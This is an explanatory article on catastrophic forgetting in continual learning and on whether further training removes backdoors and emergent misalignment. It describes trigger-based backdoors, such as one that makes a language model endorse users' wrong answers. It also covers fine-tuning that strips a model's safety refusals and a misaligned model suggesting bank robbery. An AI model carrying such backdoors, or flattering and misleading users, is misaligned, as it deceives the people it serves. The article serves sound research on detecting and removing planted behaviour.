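# The stability–plasticity trade-off in continual learning, and whether forgetting can remove malicious behaviour

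## Continual learning, forgetting and planted behaviour

Continual learning means training one neural network on a sequence of tasks or datasets, usually without full access to the earlier ones. Its best-known difficulty is that a network trained on new data tends to forget part of what it learned before. Researchers have tried to prevent this for more than thirty years. Training can also introduce harmful behaviour, sometimes by accident and sometimes because an attacker planted it. Forgetting might then be useful, which raises the question of whether later training can remove harmful behaviour without also removing useful abilities.

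Most of the difficulty is in removing only the harmful behaviour. Replacing every number in the network with a random one would erase that behaviour, but it would also erase everything else the network could do.

### What training changes

A neural network is a long series of calculations that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are called weights. A small image classifier may have a million weights, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions. What the network has learned is spread across its weights, and most of them contribute to many skills at once.

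Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples. For a classifier the usual loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label: about 0.22 if that probability is 0.8, and about 2.30 if it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

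$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step many times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from a trained model and normally uses a much smaller dataset.

The formula has no term for earlier training. If $L$ covers only the new examples, the step lowers the loss on those examples and may also shift weights that an old skill depended on. This often causes a sharp loss of earlier abilities, called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that the same network can learn both the old and new tasks if training mixes their examples, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting. Companies therefore often retrain from scratch on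 old and new data combined, which works but is expensive.

The term "continual learning" has recently broadened. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to systems that leave the weights unchanged and accumulate memories or reusable skills in software around the model. The older sense, which covers only updates to the weights, is the relevant one for behaviour trained into them.

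### Early history

The problem came to light in connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that used small neural networks as models of the mind. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the best-known experiment, published by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. They trained a network on 17 sums involving the number one, and then on 17 sums involving the number two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, correct answers to the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. Forgetting in networks was called "catastrophic" because people who learn two clashing word lists forget the first one only gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another, and none of the modified models in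 that paper prevented it. Some researchers had expected much milder effects. Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out.

In early work, Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had lost, a measure known as "savings", and found that it often took hardly any time. A network could score zero on the old items and still retain most of what it needed to produce them, which matters for whether forgetting can remove harmful behaviour. French adds that later work found cases of more thorough forgetting.

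### Stability, plasticity and three families of method

Stability is how well a model keeps what it learned earlier, and plasticity is how readily it learns something new. Improving one tends to worsen the other, which is known as the stability–plasticity dilemma, or trade-off. Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting but also prevents learning. If every new gradient can change the weights freely, the network learns quickly but may lose what it learned before.

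De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, sort the methods for managing it into three families:

- Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks, or for changing the network's outputs (the distillation loss is a penalty on outputs).
- Replay mixes stored or artificially generated examples of the old data into the new training data.
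- Parameter isolation gives each task weights of its own, which later training leaves untouched.

The boundaries between approaches are subjective. Van de Ven and colleagues count six and Hou and colleagues count four, while *FIRE* (2026), a paper on resetting weights during training, uses much the same three.

### Measuring what a model keeps

The standard measures come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Suppose a model learns $T$ tasks in order. After each task the experimenter tests it on all of them and writes $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row of the resulting table:

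$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

Backward transfer takes each old task's final accuracy, subtracts the accuracy the model had when it first learned that task, and averages the differences:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value means that later tasks improved performance on earlier ones. The sum leaves out the last task because no task comes after it.

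Take an invented case with three tasks, leaving out the tests on tasks that the model has yet to learn:

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 96% | – | – |
| After training on B | 70% | 94% | – |
| After training on C | 52% | 78% | 92% |

Average accuracy is (52 + 78 + 92) / 3 = 74%. Backward transfer is ((52 − 96) + (78 − 94)) / 2 = −30 percentage points. The diagonal of the table (96, 94, 92) is a rough measure of plasticity because it records the model's accuracy on each task just after learning it. Here it is high throughout. A less plastic model that reached 96%, 66% and 60% on the three tasks and kept that accuracy would also average 74%, but its backward transfer would be zero. Average accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a model that learned well and then forgot from one that forgot nothing because it had learned less.

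Real results show the same ambiguity. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained small networks on 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle, with one pass through the data. Twenty separate, much smaller networks, one per task, averaged 56% accuracy with no forgetting. A single network under elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, averaged 55% with a backward transfer of −19 points. Their own method, which stores old examples and alters any gradient step that would raise the loss on them, reached 86% with a backward transfer of +5 points, so a better method can improve both stability and plasticity. Longer training on each task increased forgetting in an unprotected network, whose backward transfer fell from −8 points with one pass to −40 with five.

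Forgetting scores also depend on how the network is tested. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that first learns to tell pianos from guitars and later saxophones from violins. In task-incremental learning, the network is told at test time which pair it faces. In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among all four instruments, including ones it was never trained to tell apart. This is usually much harder, so a forgetting score from one setting is weak evidence about forgetting in the other.

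A low score on an old task does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge, either. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of text-classification tasks. They then froze the "backbone", which computes a model's internal features, and retrained only the "head", the final layer that turns those features into an answer. This closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all tasks together when the original training had used replay or distillation, and about three quarters of the gap after plain sequential fine-tuning. The generative models on which they compared these methods had only 70 million to 600 million parameters (weights), and the retraining used data that a model in service would not have. Even so, much of what the usual test counts as forgetting was a mismatch between the head and the backbone.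 A behaviour that someone hopes to erase could survive in the same way.

Forgetting in language models is less uniformly severe than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before further training and wrongly after it, so that gains on some questions could not hide losses on others. In base models, which had been trained only on raw text, instruction and reasoning training caused low to moderate forgetting overall, along with moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. Hou and colleagues cite more worrying results. In one study of continual fine-tuning, forgetting grew with model size between one and seven billion parameters. On a benchmark called TRACE, training on a series of new tasks eroded a model's safety training as well as its general ability.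 Later training can therefore weaken a trained-in disposition, at least a desirable one. But when a model forgets little, it may also keep its undesirable behaviour.

### Two kinds of planted behaviour

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example, a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed limits when the sign carried a special sticker. Forgetting did not remove the backdoor when they retrained the network for another task, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

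*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple counterpart in a language model. The model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, if the user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. But a fraction of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target answer agrees with the user. After training, the phrase makes the model endorse users' mistakes instead of correcting them.

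Two numbers describe such a model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the backdoor behaviour}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

Clean performance is how well the model does on ordinary inputs without the trigger. For tasks with right answers it is simply accuracy:

$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers on inputs without the trigger}}{\text{all inputs without the trigger}}$$

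In the "Quartz ledger" example, a working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88, the same as before the attack. An owner who tests the model only on ordinary questions will therefore not notice the backdoor. The definition of a successful attack varies between studies. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which studies backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, counts any answer other than a refusal as a success. An ASR also needs a baseline, since a model without a backdoor will sometimes agree with a mistaken user or answer a request it should have refused. Cleaning has worked well if the ASR falls to that baseline, which may be above zero.

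*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats ordinary training, planting the backdoor and removing it as three successive tasks. It defines removal as complete when the backdoor has no remaining effect and the model does about as well on the ordinary task as one that never had a backdoor. In an accuracy table, the backdoor's column would collapse while the ordinary task's column held steady, whereas continual-learning methods normally try to preserve accuracy on every task.

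Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, and it has no trigger. Betley and colleagues discovered it after fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The leading explanation, which Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also examine in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, is that fine-tuning strengthens internal representations of malicious characters that the model learned from its original training text.

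Here, "malicious alignment" means any trained-in disposition to harmful behaviour, whether the behaviour appears always or only under some condition. The term is not standard in the literature.

A backdoor ties one action to a rare trigger. Ordinary training data almost never contain that trigger, so the loss on those data doesn't measure the bad behaviour, and if the backdoor weakens, it does so as a side effect of other changes. Emergent misalignment is a broad change in character that appears in answers to everyday questions, so ordinary good answers in the training data can counter it directly. Removing one through further training is therefore weak evidence that the other can be removed the same way. Researchers measure emergent misalignment by asking the model a fixed set of questions and grading the answers for malice, which they can do without knowing how the model became misaligned.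 To measure a backdoor's attack success rate, they need the trigger or at least a good guess at it.

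## Why learning one thing overwrites another, and when it does not

When a model takes a gradient step on new examples, the change in an old output depends on which weights the step changes and how sensitive the output is to those weights. A short formula combines these two factors and shows how the same training can ruin one skill but leave a backdoor untouched.

### From a change in weights to a change in output

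Let $f(x)$ be the network's output on an input $x$, such as its score for one label. The gradient of this output, $\nabla f(x)$, lists how fast the output rises as each weight rises. (The gradient in the training rule is that of the loss, not of the output.) If training moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the output on an old input changes by approximately

$$\delta(x) \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

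where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, call this change the drift. They define forgetting on an old task as the sum of the squared drifts over its test inputs:

$$F = \sum_{x} \delta(x)^2$$

Squaring makes changes in either direction count, so $F$ measures how much the outputs moved and not whether they got worse.

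Now suppose the weight change comes from one gradient step on a new example $x'$. By the chain rule, the step is $-\eta \, e(x') \, \nabla f(x')$, where $e(x')$ is the rate at which the loss rises with the output. For a loss of half the squared error, that is simply the output minus the target. Putting this step into the drift formula gives

$$\delta(x) \approx -\eta \; e(x') \; \big(\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')\big)$$

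The drift is therefore the product of the learning rate, the error on the new example, and the overlap between the two gradients. If any of these is zero, the old output does not change. Ren and Sutherland derived a formula with the same structure for language models, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to the first token of a response. In this formula, the error is a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, and the overlap is a matrix.

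The formula is exact only if the output is linear in the weights. It is a good approximation in very wide networks, where each weight barely moves and the gradients stay nearly constant (the "lazy" regime), and over short stretches of training in other networks. Doan and colleagues assume the lazy regime throughout.

### Similar tasks, unrelated tasks and identical ones

Two gradients overlap most when they point the same way and not at all when they are orthogonal (at right angles). Each task has many inputs, so Doan and colleagues compare the sets of directions that the two tasks' gradients span. They prove an upper limit on forgetting that grows with the squared cosine of the smallest angle between those sets. If every angle is 90 degrees, the limit is zero.

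The most similar tasks need not interfere most, because forgetting also depends on the network's error on the new task. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, point to the extreme case of two identical tasks, where the overlap is complete but training on the second causes no forgetting because there is no error left to correct. Forgetting in their image classifiers was worst at intermediate similarity, where the tasks overlapped enough for training on the new one to change the old outputs and differed enough to make those changes harmful. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same peak in a two-layer network simple enough to solve mathematically. That network's internal features change during training, so the peak is not a by-product of the lazy approximation.

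Similarity also depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. Ramasesh and colleagues first trained a classifier on two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks. It forgot less when the next task was another pair of objects than when it was a pair of animals. The pattern reversed when the first task was a four-way classification of both animals and objects. Learning a new pair of objects then did more damage to the old object classes than to the old animal classes, because the four-way task had forced the network to represent animals and objects differently, which reduced the overlap between them. Adding an "other" category of assorted images to the first task made new images less familiar to the network and reduced forgetting. Whether ordinary data overlap with a backdoor trigger also depends on the model, so a person can't determine this by looking at the data.

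### A backdoor with two weights

The smallest useful model of a backdoor has two weights and the output

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The first component of the input represents ordinary content and the second represents the trigger, so a clean input is (1, 0) and a triggered input is (1, 1). A positive output is the right answer and a negative output is the attacker's. With weights (1, −3), the clean input gives +1 and the triggered input gives 1 − 3 = −2. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself, so the overlap between two examples is the dot product of their inputs.

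Further training on clean inputs does not change $w_2$, because the second entry of their gradient is zero. This would be true even if the model still had something to learn from them. If $w_1$ were 0.8, clean training would raise it to 1 and lift both outputs by 0.2, but the trigger would still subtract 3.

Now add a new input, (1, 0.2), which carries a faint trace of the trigger and must give 1. The model outputs 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. Every gradient step on this input is a multiple of (1, 0.2), so training arrives at the smallest update that closes the gap:

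$$\Delta\theta = \frac{0.6}{1^2 + 0.2^2}\,(1,\ 0.2) \approx (0.58,\ 0.12)$$

The drift on the triggered input is the sum of these two numbers, about 0.7, so its output moves from −2 to about −1.3. The output is still negative, so the attack success rate remains 100%. Most of the movement came through $w_1$, which every input shares, so it also spoiled the clean output. The trigger's own effect shrank by only 4%.

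| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Clean output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored model) | 1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Clean input only | 1 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| New input (1, 0.2) only | 1.58 | −2.88 | 1.58 | −1.3 |
| New input, then clean input again | 1 | −2.88 | 1 | −1.9 |
| Both inputs together, until both are right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row shows how misleading the drift can be: a little clean training restores $w_1$ and with it most of the backdoor's strength. In the last row the backdoor is gone, since (1, 0) is the only pair of weights that gives 1 on both inputs. But it goes slowly. With a learning rate of 0.5 and half the summed squared error as the loss, $w_2$ takes about 70 steps to halve, while an error in $w_1$ disappears almost at once. Forgetting a backdoor needs overlap between the new data and the trigger, and a faint overlap needs long training. (Shrinking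 the weights towards zero would weaken $w_2$ without any overlap.)

Real networks can produce results much like those in the second row. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on small photographs that included BadNets-style triggers, then for 100 epochs on clean photographs alone. During the clean training, accuracy on clean photographs rose from 73% to 91%, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

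They explain this with a theorem that follows directly from the drift formula: if the weight changes in clean training are orthogonal to the backdoor's gradients, the outputs on triggered inputs do not change. It is less certain that the weight changes were orthogonal. The angles they measured in this experiment were about 71 to 73 degrees, which they count as near enough, but the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, and two random directions in a network of that size would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart. Some overlap was therefore probably present. As in the two-weight model, the triggered outputs may have drifted without crossing into another class, which would not change the attack success rate. Zhu and colleagues use the same geometry in their condition for complete removal, which is that training opposes the backdoor's direction and is orthogonal to the clean task's.

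### Why ordinary tasks interfere so strongly

Overlap explains how interference happens, but not why it is so severe between ordinary tasks. A network with millions of weights can change in a huge number of directions, and most of them hardly affect any given old task, so an update in a random direction would do little harm.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, investigated why actual updates do so much more. Once a network has learned a task well, its loss on that task is near a minimum. The slope there is almost zero, so the damage from a weight change depends on the curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards in the direction of the change. Peng and colleagues write the rise in the old loss as

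$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\; \alpha \; \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2 \; c$$

Here $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ is the length of the update, and $c$ measures the damage from a random update of unit length. The factor $\alpha$ is the ratio of the curvature along the real update to the curvature along a random one of the same length, so $\alpha = 1$ for a random update. For squared error on a perfectly learned task, the rise is proportional to the sum of squared drifts defined above.

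They measured $\alpha$ in three kinds of image network (ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and a small MLP-Mixer) that learned one set of photograph classes and then another. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer also learned photographs first and then the sentiment of film reviews. Very few directions had high curvature, yet nearly 10% of the new-task update, by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature. In these experiments $\alpha$ was around 1,000. Random updates of equal size caused negligible forgetting. They call the effect "adversarial alignment" because the updates move in directions to which the old task is most sensitive, as an attacker's would, though no attacker is involved. "Alignment" here refers only to the direction of the updates.

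The effect also appeared between photographs and text, so similar data can't be the whole cause. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weights learned on the old task. Training tends to make each layer's weight matrix nearly low-rank, which means that it transmits signals strongly along a few directions and very weakly along the rest. The gradient for one layer depends on the input passed forwards through the layers below and the error passed backwards through the layers above, and both end up concentrated in the few strong directions. The old task's loss is most sensitive to changes in those same directions, so updates for the new task fall in the small part of the weight space where they affect the old task most.

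This account implies that a network with a single layer should be spared, because it has no other layers to channel the gradient. For deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing between them, Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit at the first step of new training:

$$\alpha \gtrsim \frac{P}{2\,n\;\mathrm{erank}\!\left(\Sigma^{\,2(1-1/L)}\right)}$$

$P$ is the number of weights, $n$ the number of inputs, $L$ the number of layers, and $\Sigma$ the strengths of the correlations between inputs and labels in the old task. The effective rank, "erank", is roughly the number of directions that account for most of that strength. With one layer, the exponent is zero, so every direction counts equally and the limit is one half. With two layers, 784 inputs and ten labels, the limit is about 78 or more. The paper's experiments on rotated handwritten digits showed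 the same jump between one layer and two.

A further test supports the causal claim. Gradient projection methods remove the parts of each update that would disturb the old tasks' internal features, and they lowered $\alpha$ from about 1,000 to about 100. Peng and colleagues added a matching projection for the errors propagated backwards through the network. On photographs split into ten tasks, this improved one method's backward transfer from −8.4 to −1.4 points and its average accuracy from 82.0% to 86.6%. The size of the updates hardly changed, so the gain came from their direction. Accuracy on each task just after learning it fell from 89.6% to 87.9%, a small loss of plasticity.

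The theory covers much less than the experiments do, since it treats only linear networks, the first step of new training, and new data made by randomly rotating the old. The curvature formula also underestimates the forgetting seen in the experiments because it leaves out higher-order effects. The experiments included no large language models or backdoors. The BadNets result is a reason for caution about extending the account to triggers, because 100 epochs of clean training did not remove that backdoor. New training may change the weights along the directions that matter most to ordinary skills but not along those that matter to a rare trigger.

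### Forgetting that leaves the knowledge in place

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model that starts failing an old task has lost the knowledge it needs for that task. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0). Next they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training data (Task 1).

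Zheng and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. They took the model at various points in training, retrained it for one epoch on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model could give them only if it had retained them. After this retraining, accuracy was nearly 100% for every version taken from the first 150 steps and 96% for the version from the end of Task 1. They conclude that the model had kept its knowledge but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge in the required form.

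They report a similar pattern in safety training. LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. Training on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant reduced its refusal rate to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the invented biographies, because a model without safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

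The early steps of Task 1 mostly undid the weight changes of Task 0, and the lower layers, those nearest the input, played a large part. Zheng and colleagues therefore froze those layers during Task 1. Final accuracy on Task 0 rose from 11% to 44%, with Task 1 still above 99%, while elastic weight consolidation reached at most 13%. Replaying 20% of the old data did much better, at 77%, so freezing prevented only part of the loss. Results on existing models varied with how much new knowledge the training contained:

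| Model and new training | Measure | No freezing | Best result with freezing | Six layers frozen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, ten obedience examples | Harmful requests answered (lower is better) | 99.8% | 1.2% (six layers) | 1.2% |
| LLaMa-3-8B-Instruct, eight varied tasks | Average test score | 47.4 | 53.2 (three layers) | 51.9 |
| LLaMa-3-8B-Instruct, ten rounds of edited facts | Success of edits | 62.5% | 70.9% (one layer, after the first round) | 51.5% |
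| Pythia-410M, ten batches of new concepts | Accuracy on learned items | 36.0% | 42.2% (two layers, after the first batch) | 30.3% |

Freezing six layers hurt the two models that had to learn many new facts, which is the usual loss of plasticity. The same loss may explain part of the safety result, since a model with six frozen layers may simply have learned less obedience. The lower layers are also not the main source of forgetting in every network. In the image classifiers of Ramasesh and colleagues, the lower layers had barely changed, and resetting the layers nearest the output to their earlier values restored much of the old accuracy.

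*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows how hidden knowledge can come back without any retraining on it. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two groups of invented people, with the answers about each group drawn from a separate list. They then taught it about new people, with all the answers drawn from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then declined slowly. When the answers about the new people came from both lists, recall of the first group only declined slowly.

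Their explanation splits the overlap term of the drift formula into two parts. The first comes from the similarity between questions about different people's hometowns. Because of it, learning new facts with similar answers shifts the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. This shift makes the new answers more likely and masks the old ones, but it leaves the differences between the old facts almost intact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift becomes a hindrance, and training partly reverses it. The second part comes from the slight overlap between each old fact and particular new ones, which causes small drifts that add up to real erasure. In the two-weight model, $w_1$ corresponds to the common shift and $w_2$ to the specific change.

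Palit and colleagues checked this in OLMo 2 1B, an existing language model with one billion parameters. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with random attributes or on real products and their manufacturers. Old facts recovered on their own only in the runs with invented people. But subtracting the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The study tested only factual recall in one model, so it does not establish that dispositions behave the same way.

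If they do, a harmful behaviour that disappears during further training may still be in the model but unused. A common shift could suppress it within a few hundred steps, and a small amount of retraining could bring it back, which is what a relearning test checks. The OLMo result suggests that the behaviour might also return while the owner continues training on harmless data, so a low attack success rate measured once may not last.

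## How the distillation weight sets the balance

Distillation limits forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss for changes in the model's outputs. It trains a "student" model to match the outputs of a "teacher", which in continual learning is usually a frozen copy of the model from before the new training. The mismatch is the drift defined above, measured on whatever inputs are available. The distillation weight, λ, sets how much the mismatch counts relative to learning the new task.

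### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, worked out what became the standard version for image classifiers. Suppose a network recognises the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its owner wants it to recognise 200 species of bird as well, but no longer has the ImageNet photographs. The algorithm needs only the bird photographs:

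1. Run each bird photograph through the old network and record the probability it gives to each of the 1,000 old labels.
2. Add an output for each species, with random weights.
3. Train only those new weights and keep the rest frozen (the "warm-up").
4. Train all the weights together on a loss that combines the new task with the recorded outputs.

The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i q'_i \log p'_i$$

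$L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual loss on the species labels. For each old label $i$, $q_i$ is the recorded probability and $p_i$ is the student's current one (the primes mark an adjustment described below). $L_{\text{old}}$ is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. For each bird photograph, the algorithm uses the old network's response in place of a correct old label.

Without the warm-up, errors from the random new weights would disturb the layers that both tasks use. When Li and Hoiem fine-tuned on birds without distillation, accuracy on ImageNet was 50.9% with the warm-up and 42.5% without it. With distillation, the difference was about one percentage point.

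The adjustment to the probabilities uses a number called the temperature, $T$:

$$q'_i = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. If the old network gives three labels 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 turns them into about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. A confident network puts nearly all its probability on one label, but the small probabilities on the other labels show which ones it treats as similar. Raising the temperature makes the student match those small probabilities too. Li and Hoiem chose $T = 2$ by testing on held-out images, but other reasonable measures of the mismatch worked almost as well.

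They compared the method, usually with λ = 1, to three alternatives. Freezing the old network and training a new classifier on its features leaves old accuracy unchanged, so the first row below also gives the starting point. AlexNet and VGG are two image networks of the period, and all figures are percentages:

| Method | AlexNet, birds: old / new | VGG, birds: old / new | AlexNet, digits: old / new |
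|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen old network | 57.0 / 52.5 | 68.8 / 63.9 | 57.1 / 98.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.9 / 57.0 | 50.7 / 73.1 | 47.0 / 99.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 54.7 / 57.7 | 60.6 / 72.5 | 49.8 / 99.3 |
| Training on old and new data together | 55.3 / 56.6 | 68.6 / 75.0 | 57.0 / 99.3 |

On birds, distillation prevented more than half of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 0.6 points, so it improved stability with little loss of plasticity. It also outperformed a penalty on changes to the weights. Li and Hoiem suggest that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, which only a penalty on outputs would catch.

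### A weighted average of old and new

The effect of λ is easiest to see with a single output $z$. Let $y$ be the new target and $z_{\text{old}}$ the teacher's output on the same input. With squared errors, the combined loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z-y)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(z-z_{\text{old}})^2$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, so $(z-y) + \lambda(z-z_{\text{old}}) = 0$, which gives

$$z = \frac{y + \lambda z_{\text{old}}}{1+\lambda}$$

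The output that minimises the combined loss is a weighted average of the old output, with weight λ, and the new target, with weight 1. If the old output is 0 and the new target is 1, the result is 1 for λ = 0, 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.2 for λ = 4. The same is true of probabilities trained with the usual classification loss, provided the temperature is 1.

With λ = 0 the method is plain fine-tuning. As λ grows without limit, the output stays at its old value and the model learns nothing that contradicts the teacher. The final error on the new target is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ times the original disagreement between teacher and target, so a larger λ increases the error only where the two disagree. Where the old output is already correct, every λ gives the same answer.

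A very large λ can also make training unstable. The student starts out identical to the teacher, so the distillation term has no gradient until the student drifts. In the one-output case, each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to the weighted average by $1 - \eta(1+\lambda)$. With a learning rate η of 0.5 and λ = 1, that factor is zero and the output reaches the average in one step. With λ = 4, it is −1.5, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Li and Hoiem sometimes saw both tasks get worse when λ was too large, and they suspect that a large λ acts like an excessive learning rate for the old task.

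In Li and Hoiem's classifier, unlike in this case, objects and birds have separate outputs, so no single output has two conflicting targets. The tasks conflict only through their shared weights, and one set of weights may work for both. This helps to explain why distillation reduced accuracy on the new task so little. In a language model, old and new behaviour both depend on the same next-word probabilities. If the teacher and the new data make different words likely after the same text, the student's probabilities have to be a compromise between the two.

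Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare. Some papers give the old loss a weight between 0 and 1 and the new loss the remainder, so a weight of 0.9 corresponds to λ = 9 here. The sizes of the two losses also vary with the dataset and the number of labels. *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (2021) uses base values of 5, 20 and 600 for three image datasets.

### Measured sweeps

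*Incremental Learning of Object Detectors without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2017) reports results for different values of λ that largely match what the weighted average predicts. The experiments added new classes to a network that finds and labels objects in photographs. With λ = 0.1, the network learned the new classes easily but forgot more of the old ones. With λ = 10, training became unstable and the network learned the new classes less well. A value of 1 gave a good balance. After the network learned ten new classes without distillation, it scored only 12.8% on the ten old ones (in mean average precision, a standard measure for this task). With distillation, the network scored 63.1%, compared with 69.8% for one trained on all 20 classes at once.

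A newer sweep shows mostly the cost. Yoon (2026), in *Neural Subspace Reallocation*, trained LoRA modules on a frozen ResNet-18, which learned 100 classes of small photographs in five tasks of 20. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two, because average accuracy minus four fifths of backward transfer gives the average accuracy just after learning each task:

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
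|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.453 | 0.459 | 0.402 | 0.376 | 0.312 |
| Backward transfer | −0.002 | −0.003 | −0.050 | −0.011 | −0.005 |
| Accuracy just after learning | 0.455 | 0.461 | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.316 |

The sweep shows a loss of plasticity, since accuracy just after learning fell by almost a third between λ = 0 and λ = 3. But the model forgot almost nothing at λ = 0, so distillation had almost no forgetting to prevent. Yoon still describes the result as a clear trade-off, with its best point at λ = 0.1.

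The table also comes from a single run. Yoon's main experiment used λ = 0.1 and three runs, and its average accuracy was 0.405 with a standard deviation of 0.056. The gap between 0.453 and 0.459 is therefore far too small to show which λ is best. Backward transfer averaged −0.068 in those three runs, so forgetting was unusually low in the sweep's run. A sweep over more runs might therefore find some benefit from distillation. The peak in forgetting at λ = 0.3 may also be chance.

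*Energy-Structured Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2026) presents another method based on LoRA, which was much less sensitive to λ. Its performance hardly changed between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. Removing distillation made it noticeably worse on a dataset of car models but only slightly worse on the others. Both LoRA methods also protect against forgetting in other ways, so λ has less effect.

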